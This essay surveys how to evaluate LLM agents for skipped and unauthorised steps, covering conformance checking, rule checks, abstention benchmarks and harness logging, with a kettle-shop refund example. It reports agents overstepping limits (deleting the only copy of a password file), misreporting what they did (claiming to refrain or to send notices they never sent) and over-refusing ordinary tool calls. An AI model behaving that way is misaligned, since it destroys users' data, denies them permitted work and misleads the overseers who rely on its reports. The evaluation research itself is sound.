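For coding agents, the extra actions can be destructive. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and an old file holding the only copy of a system's passwords. Three of the four agents shown deleted that file. The paper counts an unauthorised action as overeager if it changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. This definition is narrower than counting every unnecessary lookup, and probably better suited to agents that have to explore before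 they act.

Their experiments also show that the wording of a test can hide overstepping. In the paired scenarios, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1% of them when that passage was removed. A prompt that lists the boundaries tests whether the agent can follow them, while most users expect it to infer them from the request. The product around the model also made a large difference. Across 500 scenarios, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had overstepping rates of 0.2–4.5%, compared with 5.4–27.7% for three more permissive products.

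### Prohibitions in long conversations

Rules about what not to do may weaken as a conversation grows. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports 4,416 trials with 12 models. In the title, an "omission constraint" is a duty to refrain, such as "never refund to a different card", which an agent breaks by acting. A "commission constraint" is a duty to act, such as "always send a notice", which an agent breaks by omitting the action. Zhang and colleagues use the words the other way round, to name the errors, so their "omission" is a needed call that the agent did not make.

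In each trial, the model investigated a simulated software fault and, at the second turn, read a policy with eight rules. Three rules required every response to include an opening label, an incident number and a closing tag. Five prohibited bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a long summary of the incident, and software checked the summary against all eight rules. Some trials also lengthened the context with 20 tool descriptions.

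Mistral Large 3 gave the clearest result when tested without the added descriptions. Its summaries obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. All of its summaries included the incident number. Gamage reports results for each rule for four models, and three of them broke prohibitions more often than requirements. The fourth, Gemma 4 31B, broke a rule in two of its 363 trials.

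The title generalises beyond these results. Most of the decline comes from one rule, the ban on bullet points, which a model is particularly likely to break when asked for a detailed summary. Mistral still avoided "however" in at least 90% of trials at every depth. Compliance with some requirements was also low, with Qwen 3.5 including the closing tag in at most 47% of trials at any depth. Gamage attributes the decline to the policy receiving less of the model's attention as text accumulates, but he could not measure this directly. He also notes that compliance with requirements may persist because the model's earlier responses contain examples to copy, whereas avoiding a bullet point leaves none.

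All eight rules concern formatting, so the study does not show that agents forget prohibitions on tool calls, such as those that reveal passwords or pay the wrong card. That risk is still worth testing. If the same pattern held in the kettle shop, the agent would keep sending notices in long conversations but begin sending refunds to the wrong cards, and checking only for required steps would not reveal the errors.

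### Why both errors need a score

A test that measures only unnecessary tool calls can reward a model for omitting necessary ones, and vice versa. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports an example in a four-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on public data in which about 16% of the examples began without a tool call. After tuning, the model declined 230 of BFCL's 240 irrelevance prompts, up from 213, but it also made no call on 374 of 400 simple requests that needed one. The original model had called a tool on all 400. Filtering the training data restored the needed calls, but the model then declined only 180 of the irrelevance prompts.

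*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that tests of excessive refusal cannot measure how often a model goes ahead when it shouldn't, because they contain only safe requests. Conversely, an agent that does nothing may score well on a benchmark made up mainly of requests it should refuse.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when to act and when not to, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in one version of each pair and not in the other, and the versions differ in a single detail of the instruction, the tools or the stored data. The reasons for not acting include a missing parameter, contradictory instructions, conflicting evidence and a failed tool. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. One that acts with probability p regardless of the task passes a pair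 with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. Models released after May 2026 may do better, but the gap is still informative because it appeared in all but one of the 17 models.

Liu and colleagues check both the tool calls and the final message. When the agent should hold back, it must also say so or ask a question; stopping silently counts as a failure. In 17.8% of these runs, the agent took no critical action but did not explain itself. In 19.7%, it acted without objecting, and in 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have refrained. The silent runs did no immediate damage, but in the kettle shop the customer would be left waiting for a refund because the agent never said it wouldn't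 issue one.

A combined score is useful for ranking agents, but the two error rates should appear beside it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with a very different balance of errors. Claude was right in 76.5% of the tasks that required action and 79.0% of those that required restraint, while Gemini was right in 90.5% and 65.4%. A company whose agent makes irreversible payments would probably prefer Claude's balance. For an agent that mostly answers questions about delivery dates, unnecessary refusals may be the worse mistake.

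## How can skipped steps be found in a log?

When an agent issues a refund without checking eligibility, the harness can record the refund, but the skipped check produces no event, and every line of the log may look normal. A tester can find the omission only by comparing the log with a description of what should have happened. This description can be a model of the whole procedure, which specifies the permitted sequences of steps, or a list of rules that each run must satisfy. Business-process researchers worked with both long before language-model agents existed.

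### Aligning a run with the procedure

Process mining analyzes business processes through the event logs that companies' IT systems keep. Conformance checking, a part of process mining, compares those logs with a prescribed process. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, call alignment the state of the art in this field.

An alignment matches a run with the permitted sequence closest to it. Schwanen and van der Aalst (2026), in *Computational Complexity of Alignments*, define it through three kinds of move:

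- In a synchronous move, the log and the procedure advance together, because the next event in the log is also the next step in the procedure.
- In a log move, only the log advances, so the event is extra.
- In a model move, only the procedure advances, so the step is missing from the log.

Suppose an agent in the kettle shop identifies the customer, looks up the order, pays the refund, pays it again and sends the notice.

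| Event in the log | Step in the procedure | Move | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| identify customer | identify customer | synchronous | 0 |
| look up order | look up order | synchronous | 0 |
| – | check eligibility | model move (missing) | 1 |
| – | obtain confirmation | model move (missing) | 1 |
| issue refund | issue refund | synchronous | 0 |
| issue refund | – | log move (extra) | 1 |
| send notice | send notice | synchronous | 0 |

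This alignment costs 3, and no other is cheaper. Rehse and colleagues turn the cost into a score, called fitness, by comparing it with the worst case. In the worst case nothing matches, which gives five log moves for the five events and six model moves for the six steps, or 11 in total:

fitness = 1 − (optimal cost / worst-case cost) = 1 − 3/11 ≈ 0.73

The list of moves is more useful than the score because it shows that the eligibility check and the confirmation are missing. It doesn't show which payment was the extra one, since matching either payment gives the same score. A model move shows only that the log has no matching event. To conclude that the agent omitted the step, evaluators also need to know that the step was due and possible, and that the harness would have recorded it.

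Giving every deviation the same penalty makes the score misleading, because a missing confirmation then counts no more than any other deviation. The table below compares three runs with one deviation each, first with a penalty of 1 for every deviation and then with a penalty of 10 for a missing confirmation.

| Run | Fitness, equal costs | Fitness, missing confirmation costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order twice | 1 − 1/13 ≈ 0.92 | 1 − 1/22 ≈ 0.95 |
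| Never sends the notice | 1 − 1/11 ≈ 0.91 | 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 |
| Never asks for confirmation | 1 − 1/11 ≈ 0.91 | 1 − 10/20 = 0.50 |

If all deviations carry equal penalties, an agent that pays out without asking scores almost the same as one that makes a harmless second lookup. Schwanen and van der Aalst allow unequal penalties because one missing activity may not matter while another ruins the process. But the choice of 10 is a judgement about the business and can't be derived from the log or the algorithm.

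Penalties can also distinguish a call with different arguments from a missing call. During model training, *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compares each run with a single reference run. The penalty is 0.5 for a call to the right tool with different arguments, and 1 for a missing call, an extra call or a call to the wrong tool.

Finding the optimal alignment can be slow when a procedure permits many sequences. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is NP-complete even for some simple classes of model, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. For procedures built from nested sequences, choices and parallel parts, the problem is tractable if each activity appears only once. The kettle shop's six steps meet that condition.

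### Rules that a run must satisfy

A tester can also write separate rules and leave everything else unrestricted. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of rule forms called checks. In an ordering check, the "anchor" is the call that fixes the position of the other call.

| Check | A run passes if |
|---|---|
| `call(t, a)` | the agent calls tool t with arguments a at least once |
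| `no_call(t, a)` | the agent never makes that call |
| `after(A, anchor)` | every call A comes after an anchor call, or A never occurs |
| `before(A, anchor)` | every call A comes before an anchor call, or A never occurs |
| `follows(A, anchor)` | both calls occur, and A comes after the anchor |
| `precedes(A, anchor)` | both calls occur, and A comes before the anchor |

A check constrains only the arguments it lists. For example, `call(issue_refund, amount=60)` accepts a refund of $60 to any card.

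The difference between `after` and `follows` matters for omissions. If the only rule is that the refund must come after the eligibility check, an agent that does nothing passes, because there is no refund to judge. That agent fails `precedes(check_eligibility, issue_refund)`, which requires both calls. But under Anand and colleagues' formula for `precedes`, one correctly ordered pair is enough, so an agent that issues a refund, checks eligibility, then issues another refund would pass. To catch both agents, the kettle shop could use `call` to require the refund and `after` to require that it come after the eligibility check.

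Other researchers write such rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, next or eventually. In that notation, the duty to send a notice after a refund is

G(refund → F notice)

where G means "at every point in the run" and F means "at this point or later". A program can test this rule on a finished log without a language model, and it gives the same verdict each time.

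An agent can't break a rule of this kind while it is still working, because it may still send the notice. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check such rules after the run. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, treat the duty as pending and count it as failed if the session ends without the required response. So the log has to record the end of the run, because if it breaks off after the refund, a reader can't tell whether the agent went on to send the notice.

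Xiao and colleagues also pair each duty with an assumption about the agent's surroundings. For example, an agent may have to keep refunds within an authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid information about it. If the service fails, the evaluation records a failed assumption and does not count an excessive refund against the agent. This separates software faults from faults in the agent's conduct, which an alignment based only on the order of steps would mix together.

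Elkoussy and Perez combine many rules into one compliance score by giving each rule a weight:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the violated rules / weight of all rules)

The weights raise the same problem as alignment costs. If the kettle shop had ten rules of equal weight, an agent that broke only the confirmation rule would score 0.9.

### Generating checks from a manual

Writing checks by hand is slow when a manual runs to dozens of pages, so MANTRA generates them. It splits the manual into passages, links passages that refer to each other, and samples a few at a time. A language model (GPT-5.4 in the experiments) invents a scenario with specific names, amounts and stored data, then writes checks for it. Because the scenario specifies the data, it is often clear which steps are required. In one scenario, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock, so the checks can forbid a purchase order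 outright.

Because the generated checks may be wrong, MANTRA has the language model write a second description of the same passages, independently of the checks. This "world model" lists facts that can change, such as whether someone has checked the inventory. It also states when the agent may call each tool and what the call changes. Software translates the checks and the world model into logical formulas. Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying such formulas, then looks for runs of up to 16 calls on which the two give different results.

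Z3 searches for two kinds of run. The first kind passes every check but breaks a condition in the world model, which suggests that the checks are too weak. In the monitor scenario, an early version of the checks required the agent to check the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but allowed either order. Z3 produced a run that assigned the worker first. The world model allowed the assignment only after an inventory check, so MANTRA added a `precedes` check. The second kind of run is permitted by the world model but fails exactly one check, which suggests that this check is too strict.

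Z3 can detect a disagreement but can't determine which side misinterprets the manual. A language model decides that and proposes a repair, for up to five rounds. The final benchmark contains 285 of the 703 generated cases. Anand and colleagues discarded cases that still needed a human decision, and they observe that such conflicts come mainly from ambiguous passages. The benchmark therefore probably tests clear rules more than unclear ones.

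If the language model makes the same mistake in both descriptions, Z3 finds no conflict. Anand and colleagues read all the automatically accepted cases and found no such shared mistake. However, the checks in one of their printed examples don't match the accompanying extract from the manual. The user asks the agent to give a patient eye drops for an irritation, but an inspection reveals a faint glow, for which the extract prescribes anti-radiation medication. The checks require the agent to give "bed_rest" instead, so an agent that followed the extract would fail for missing a required call.

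### What the agents missed

The 285 tasks cover six domains: company procurement and travel, airline cabin safety, a medical guide from a video game, and the airline, retail and telecom policies of τ²-Bench. Anand and colleagues ran each of six models five times on every task. Most of the models were small, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The runs produced 10,895 failed checks.

| Reason for the failure | Failed checks | Share |
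|---|---|---|
| Required call missing | 6,349 | 58% |
| Anchor call missing | 2,006 | 18% |
| Forbidden call made | 2,184 | 20% |
| Calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| No option in an "or" check satisfied | 105 | 1% |

Missing required calls and missing anchors together account for 76% of the failures. Anand and colleagues conclude that agents skip a required call more often than they make calls in the wrong order.

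The figure somewhat overstates skipping because a call with the wrong arguments also counts as missing. If a check requires a $60 refund and the agent refunds $50, the log contains a refund call, but it doesn't match the check. Anand and colleagues removed some checks that required an exact delivery address, since an agent that wrote "United Kingdom" instead of "UK" would have failed.

The percentages also count checks rather than mistakes. In one cabin-safety task, a passenger shouts at the crew and won't stow his bag. One check requires the agent to notify the captain, and two more require it to do so before trying to calm the passenger and before coordinating a report. An agent that never notifies the captain fails all three checks because of one omission.

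The names of the missing tools still support the main conclusion. Most of the tools with the highest counts only retrieve information, such as item details in the retail tasks (615 failures) and inventory in the procurement tasks (449). A lookup often needs little more than an identifier, so skipping is a more likely explanation for these failures than wrong arguments.

In one retail task, a customer wants to swap an item in an order that the shop can no longer modify. Qwen3.6 (36 billion parameters) made six lookups, changed nothing and passed all five attempts. Two smaller models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, looked up the order, tried to change it immediately and failed all five. Their runs failed two kinds of check because the agents skipped the item lookups and made a forbidden change. An agent that read the order, saw that no change was possible and stopped would apparently fail too, because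 the checks require it to look up both items even when those lookups no longer serve a purpose.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial workflows with up to 50 required calls, and all seven did worst on the rules about the overall order of calls. This result and the 2% share for wrong order may largely describe the same behaviour, although they seem to conflict. Anand and colleagues put an ordering check in the "missing" category when its anchor is absent, while in Elkoussy and Perez's scheme a missing call may also break a rule about the whole sequence.

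### Running the procedure as a program

SOPBench, the source of the earlier driving-test example, compares the agent with a working program. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's first version. The agent and the program have the same tools and data, but the agent reads the rules in ordinary language and the program enforces them in code. The program is called an oracle because the evaluation treats its verdicts as correct.

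A run has to pass three tests. First, whenever the agent takes an action that fulfils a request, such as a bank transfer, the oracle calculates whether the conditions for that action hold. Second, the agent's final database must match the oracle's. Third, the agent must have made the required checks before each action. A directed graph links each action to the checks it requires.

In the kettle shop, an agent that skipped only the eligibility check would pass the first two tests, because the kettle was eligible and the database is correct, but it would fail the third. The graph also allows for alternatives. For instance, the agent can identify a driver by verifying either a password or a social security number, so skipping one doesn't count as an omission if the agent verified the other. By default, the user sends only one instruction, so that setting can't be used to test whether an agent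 stops to ask for confirmation.

The first version of *SOPBench* had 663 tasks in five domains. GPT-4o passed 69% of them, and the six other general-purpose models passed 31–49%. The reasoning model o1 passed 92% of the healthcare tasks. When a simulated user tried to talk the agent into forbidden actions, GPT-4o's pass rate in healthcare fell from 82% to 53%. The current version has over 900 cases in seven domains, and many of the 18 models tested again passed only 30–50%.

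All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current agents. The types of error are more informative. The most common error was failing to follow the required sequence of verifications, followed by wrong decisions about whether to act. Database mismatches came third, partly because some actions leave the database unchanged, according to Li and colleagues.

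### Branches, order, repetition and unwritten norms

The methods differ most when a procedure has branches. Suppose the kettle shop's procedure has two branches after the eligibility check. One is confirmation, refund and notice, and the other is refusal. An agent finds the kettle eligible but refuses the refund. An alignment based only on the order of steps gives this run a fitness of 1, because "identify, look up, check, refuse" is a permitted sequence. Rehse and colleagues note that researchers have extended conformance checking to the data in a case, which would let the model tie each branch to the result of the check.

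Unequal penalties can lead an alignment to the wrong branch. In the shortcut run, the agent identifies the customer, looks up the order, pays and sends the notice. If every deviation has a penalty of 1, the refund branch fits best, with two missing steps. Raising the penalty for a missing confirmation to 10 brings that branch's total to 11. The refusal branch totals only 4, because the check and the refusal are missing and the payment and notice are extra. The alignment with the lowest total then no longer lists the confirmation as missing. Raising the penalty for an extra payment to 10 as well would make the refund branch fit best again, with a total of 11 against 13.

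Other methods use the facts of a case to choose which branch of the procedure applies. *Beyond IVR* (2026) presents JourneyBench, a customer-support benchmark that represents each procedure as a graph whose conditions select the next task. SOPBench's oracle evaluates conditions in code. MANTRA avoids having to choose a branch by writing checks for one scenario at a time. That works for a benchmark but not for a company's daily log, where nobody has established the facts of each case in advance.

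When steps can acceptably happen in more than one sequence, checking a log against a single strict sequence produces false omissions. If a customer opens with an order number, for example, the agent may look up the order before identifying the customer. Aligning that run with the six steps as written gives one missing step and one extra step, so its fitness is 1 − 2/12, or about 0.83. The shop can fix this by modelling the first two steps as parallel. Rules, by contrast, permit any sequence they don't forbid, so checking against them doesn't penalize harmless variation but also misses harmful sequences that the rules' author didn't foresee.

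Sequence models and rules also differ in how they handle repetition. Aligning the log with the kettle procedure shows the second refund as an extra event without needing a special rule. The rule that every refund must lead to a notice doesn't catch it, because one notice after both refunds satisfies the rule for each. Xiao and colleagues can limit the number of calls with a counter. MANTRA has no counter, but it can limit a call to one use by forbidding matching calls before and after it. Some of its generated checks imposed this limit on a laboratory test that the manual did not restrict, and Anand and colleagues removed them by hand. But a sequence model needs an explicit loop to accept harmless repetition, such as a second lookup after the customer corrects a typing error. JourneyBench's graphs contain no loops, so a run can't return to an earlier task.

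None of these methods can detect the omission of a step that nobody specified. Some norms are hard to express as tool calls even when the manual states them. For example, the cabin-safety manual says passengers should not hear about a bomb threat. A check that forbids all announcements would be too broad, and one that forbids a particular sentence would miss announcements that reveal the threat in other words.

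A company could instead learn a model from past cases, which may reveal customary steps that no manual lists. *Stochastic Alignments* (2025) compares an unusual case with a model learned from travel-permit records. A matching path in the model contained two steps by the travel administration that the case lacked. The paper describes this only as a possible policy violation. The path had a probability of 0.32%, so the "expected" steps belonged to a route that cases rarely took. Bad habits in past cases also carry over into a learned model. If earlier agents in the kettle shop usually skipped the confirmation, a refund without it would look normal under the model.

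## What should an evaluation harness record?

An evaluator looking for omissions needs a fuller log than one who only wants to know what the agent did. A missing entry is evidence of a skipped step only if the harness would have recorded that step.

### Inputs, execution and outputs

Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task's instructions and constraints, the system prompt, the tools, the stop conditions and the initial state of the environment. The execution is the loop of model outputs, tool calls, results and errors. The outputs are the final submission, the reason the loop ended and the grading.

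The log should contain the exact text the model received. This can be hard to reconstruct later because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions. These instructions can also conflict. Kirgis and colleagues mention an evaluation in which the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible. Someone who saw only the benchmark's prompt might blame the agent for ignoring it.

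The harness should also log tool definitions for a similar reason: an agent can't omit a call to `check_eligibility` if it never had that tool. The kettle shop would also need to save the version of the procedure in force at the time. Otherwise, if it later cut the return window from 30 days to 10, a refund that was correct under the old window could look like a mistake.

A harness should record the provider and time of each request, because a model's name may not identify the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine models on nine benchmarks through one harness, reports that some providers changed a model's weights without notice while keeping its name, and that services such as OpenRouter could supply versions compressed to different degrees. The provider and time don't reveal such a change, but they can help explain why an agent suddenly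 began to skip steps.

The harness should save each tool call's name, arguments, identifier and time, along with its result or error. It should also distinguish its own retries from the agent's, because only the agent's retries are part of the agent's behaviour. The harness may resend a request because the model's API failed, and the agent may call a tool again because the tool returned an error.

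Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, a suite of 300 agent tasks, use such errors in their scoring. In some experiments, their simulated services fail at random, and the robustness score is

robustness = tools that failed and later succeeded / tools that failed

Suppose the kettle shop's refund and notice tools each fail once, and only the refund succeeds on a later attempt. The agent has recovered from one of the two failures, so its robustness is 1/2. Calculating this requires a log that includes failed calls as well as successful ones.

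The reason a run ended can explain a missing step. Cao and colleagues describe an airline task in which GPT-5 refused a customer's invalid requests and then offered her a new booking for $186. The simulated customer accepted, but the same message contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent had no further turn in which to make the booking.

Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision, since LLM judges vary and matching rules can be brittle. The rubric is particularly important when it changes between evaluations, as it does by default in LiveMCPBench. Without the rubric, a saved verdict doesn't show whether the judge checked for a particular step. If the harness saves the grader's input, a second grader can judge the same run, so the agent doesn't have to be run again.

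How much of this an evaluator needs depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues note that the execution alone may be enough to find capable actions, but that deciding whether an agent exploited a loophole also requires the full instructions. To establish that an agent omitted a step, an evaluator needs the inputs, which show what steps the agent had to take and had tools for; the execution, which shows whether it took them; and the stop reason, which shows whether the run ended too soon.

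### Reads, writes and messages

A list of tool names and arguments is not enough to judge a procedure. Cao and colleagues call such logs "structurally complete but semantically lossy" because they don't connect the agent's statements with the data and rules it had seen. The researchers label each action as a read, write or message, and also record the policy, the tool results and the conversation as separate kinds of observation. An evaluator can then make four comparisons.

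| Comparison | What it tests | Error in the kettle shop |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results with messages | whether the agent reported data correctly | The order tool returns $60, and the agent tells the customer $66. |
| Policy with messages | whether it stated the rules correctly | The agent says the return window is 14 days. |
| Policy with actions | whether it followed the rules | The agent pays without checking eligibility. |
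| Messages with actions | whether its words match its calls | The agent says it sent a notice but made no such call. |

Omissions appear in two of these comparisons. Cao and colleagues' error codes for policy violations include one for a missing required check. Their codes for disagreements between an agent's words and its tool calls include one for an action it claimed but did not take, and another for an action it took but did not mention.

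Some rules depend on temporary conditions, such as whether the customer has logged in. Cao and colleagues therefore separate this session state from the database. In their example, an agent looks up a flight booking, which is correct only if the customer has already proved her identity. The call and its arguments are the same either way, so the harness has to save the session state at the time of each read.

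Cao and colleagues also counted how many actions in the benchmark's reference solution each agent failed to perform. GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 both averaged 0.23 missing actions in the retail tasks, but GPT-5 complied with the policy in 91% of runs and Mistral-Large-3 in only 50%. Counting missing reference actions is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the whole run with the policy.

### Evidence the agent does not write

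The harness should store an agent's statement that it has refunded the kettle separately from evidence that the refund happened, because agents sometimes make such statements falsely. The tool result is better evidence, but it shows only what the tool returned at that moment, which may have been "processing".

The payment service's own log shows which requests reached the service, including any that the agent sent without calling `issue_refund`. For example, an agent that can run shell commands might contact the service from a script, which the harness would record only as a shell command.

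Snapshots of the database before and after the run show what changed. The earlier snapshot is necessary because a refund in the final database might have been there from the start. But snapshots don't show reads, and they can miss a change that the agent later reversed. If the agent changed the customer's address and then changed it back, the two snapshots could be identical while the service's log contained both changes.

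Ye and colleagues combine service logs, a trace kept by the harness, and a snapshot taken after the run. They run each task in an isolated container, with simulated services such as email and customer records outside it. Each service logs every request it receives from startup. During the run, the harness keeps its trace outside the container, where the agent can't see it. The scoring scripts and reference answers enter the container only after the agent stops. The harness then takes the snapshot by running checks and collecting the files the agent produced.

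The grader applies 2,159 rubric items across the 300 tasks, about seven per task. Each item stores the evidence behind its verdict, so a reader can trace a score to a particular request or file. The amount of independent evidence varies by task. The 101 tasks with images, video or documents use no simulated services, so they have no service logs, and in the 38 dialogue tasks the conversation is the only record.

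Ye and colleagues gave an LLM judge the full transcript, including every tool call, and the grader's source code, but withheld the service logs and snapshots. In more than 2,000 runs by five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the full pipeline found (44%) and 15 of 118 failures to recover from errors (13%).

This is weaker evidence for separate logs than it seems. Ye and colleagues explain that their grader found the safety violations by matching strings in the arguments of tool calls. The judge had those arguments too, but it did not match the strings reliably and sometimes excused the agent's behaviour. So the experiment mainly supports using code for exact checks. A cleaner test would give the same code-based grader only the transcript and count the violations it missed.

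### A ledger of required steps

Even when complete, these records contain only events, so an evaluation can miss actions the agent omitted. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, compared four ways of detecting wrong tool calls, two of which measure the model's uncertainty about the tokens in the call. In 311 of 4,147 steps, the agent failed to make a required call. Bhandari and Lingthep labelled these steps as errors but left them out of the comparison because they had no call tokens to measure. They had already removed 771 records that only marked the end of the expected calls. Without separate labels, a missed call would have looked the same as a step where no call was due.

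A harness could avoid this confusion by keeping a ledger with one row for each required step. The design below is a synthesis and not an existing standard, but most of its fields have precedents:

- **Source of the duty.** This is the rule, request, tool requirement or promise that made the step necessary. When Kirgis and colleagues used LLM judges to find policy violations, they required each explanation to cite where the policy stated the rule.
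- **Condition.** This is the circumstance in which the step becomes due. ContractEval and SOPBench both work out obligations from the facts of a case.
- **Status.** The step may be done, omitted, failed, blocked, not due or declined. Bhandari and Lingthep's label for a missing call is a precedent for recording an omission explicitly.
- **Evidence.** This is the saved item that supports the status, as in Ye and colleagues' rubric.
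- **Stated reason.** This is the agent's own explanation, if it gave one. The evaluation framework Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a partial precedent. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, its log can hold an approver's reason for allowing or rejecting a tool call, but it has no equivalent for a call the agent never proposed.

For the shortcut run in the kettle shop, where the agent skipped the eligibility check and the confirmation, the ledger would look like this:

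| Required step | Source of the duty | Condition | Status | Evidence | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | procedure, step 1 | customer asks for a refund | done | lookup call and the account it returned | – |
| Look up the order | procedure, step 2 | customer identified | done | order call; $60, delivered 12 days ago | – |
| Check eligibility | procedure, step 3 | order found | omitted | tool available; no request in the trace or the service's log | none |
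| Obtain confirmation | procedure, step 4 | order eligible | omitted | full conversation; no question before the payment | none |
| Issue the refund | procedure, step 5 | order eligible and customer agrees | done too early | payment log; $60 to the original card | none |
| Send a notice | procedure, step 6 | refund paid | done | one new notice in the outbox | – |

An outcome check would count the payment as correct, but the ledger lists it as early because the customer had not yet agreed. The confirmation was due because the kettle was eligible. The agent never established its eligibility, so the harness has to do so by applying the eligibility rule to the snapshot from before the run.

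The ledger also needs an "unknown" status. If the harness had not saved the customer's messages, nobody could tell whether the agent had obtained confirmation, so there would be no basis for marking that step "omitted".

The evaluator or the harness should fill in every field except the stated reason, since an agent's assessment of its own steps would be another claim. The stated reason should quote the agent directly. If the agent gave none, the empty field is still informative. Kirgis and colleagues cite work at UK AISI that separates "hard" refusals, in which the model refuses outright, from "soft" ones, in which it stops engaging with the task. The step is missing in both cases, but the evaluator can tell that the agent meant to leave it undone only when the agent refuses outright.

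An agent's reasoning text might include a reason that it never gave the customer. Kirgis and colleagues consider this text especially useful because an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts. Cao and colleagues left it out of their framework and note that logging it would increase delay and token use. Reasoning text is also the agent's own account, so it can't replace the service's log as evidence.

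Besides a ledger of required steps, the harness needs a separate list of reads and writes that match no step in the ledger, such as a second, unrequested refund. Steps in a written procedure are easy to enter in the ledger before the run. But if the agent promises the customer something during the run, a person or a language model has to notice the promise so that it can be added.

The agent should not see the ledger during a test, because it would serve as a checklist and make the task easier. A company that wants to give the agent this checklist when it works with real customers should also include it in the test, since the checklist is then part of the scaffold.

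### Logging tools in use

Inspect already records much of what such a ledger would need. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its own operation, has a generative AI vocabulary that covers some of the same information. The table compares Inspect's event types with the attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*.

| Information | Inspect | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | messages sent to the model | system instructions and messages |
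| Tool definitions | tools available for each model call | tool list, without optional details by default |
| Tool calls | arguments, result and error | arguments, and the result if the call succeeded |
| Retries | number of repeated model requests | no attribute |
| Changes of state | changes to the harness's own task data | no attribute |
| End of the run | limit that stopped it | reason each model response ended |
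| Grading | score and target | score and explanation |
| Required step not taken | no event type | no attribute |

Inspect's entries for changes of state cover only the data that the harness itself holds about the task. If the kettle shop's database runs as a separate service, the tester has to add snapshots of it.

Inspect logs can also have gaps. For commands and files in the agent's isolated environment, the log keeps only the first 100 lines of input and output, so a confirmation number on line 140 would be missing. Bugs can cause more gaps. UK AISI's release notes list fixes for agent commands that bypassed the transcript, events that the harness dropped, and samples that were missing when users read a log. Before concluding that an agent omitted a step, a tester can run a scripted agent that takes every required step and check that the log shows them all.

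Someone may also change a log after the run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect's function for correcting a score records the old value, who changed it and why. But users can edit the log in code and save the file again. The correction history helps with honest mistakes, but protecting against deliberate changes requires a copy that the evaluator cannot overwrite.

Kapoor and colleagues' harness for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, recorded all model calls through the logging service Weave. Its 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 in total. The logs hold more than 2.5 billion tokens, or about 115,000 per run, which is too much for people to read in full. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, to search them with language models.

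The analysis with Docent covered four of the nine benchmarks and showed that a ready-made scaffold for τ-bench's airline tasks had leaked data to the agent, which invalidated the scaffold's results. The scores alone had not revealed the leak. Kapoor and colleagues discovered it only after paying for the runs, and they excluded the scaffold.

### Incompatible formats

Model providers return data in different forms and count tokens differently. Kapoor and colleagues had to build a single software layer to reconcile them, and found bugs in Weave in the process. Converters can resolve some incompatibilities between tools. For instance, Transluce's *Inspect*, a page in Docent's documentation, describes a function that converts Inspect's log files to Docent's format.

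Kirgis and colleagues see some benefit in the current variety of log formats, because settling on one too early could lock in a poor design. They still want tools to be able to read each other's logs, since otherwise other researchers will struggle to reproduce an analysis.

OpenTelemetry's vocabulary may eventually serve this purpose, but it is still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved it to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by August 21. An earlier version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, specified that existing software should keep producing the old format unless users chose the new one. Two traces from the same month can therefore store the provider under different names, `gen_ai.system` in the old format and `gen_ai.provider.name` in the new one,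 and a search for only one of them would miss some runs.

### Storage, personal data and access

Agent logs grow quickly because the scaffold usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each of n steps adds m tokens, and the harness saves every request in full, the log contains

m + 2m + … + nm = m·n(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 100 steps of 500 tokens each, that is 2,525,000 tokens, although the conversation itself has only 50,000. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the file more efficiently. UK AISI reports that this makes logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks, and smaller still on longer tasks. To save more space, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for each model's first few calls and for calls that failed, unless the user asks for all of them.

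Reading the logs also costs money. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a few logs closely yields more information than additional runs. They are answering the objection that evaluators with a fixed budget should pay for more runs instead of having models read million-token transcripts several times. Their answer seems right for omissions, because a grader that can't detect a missing confirmation will also miss it in any additional runs.

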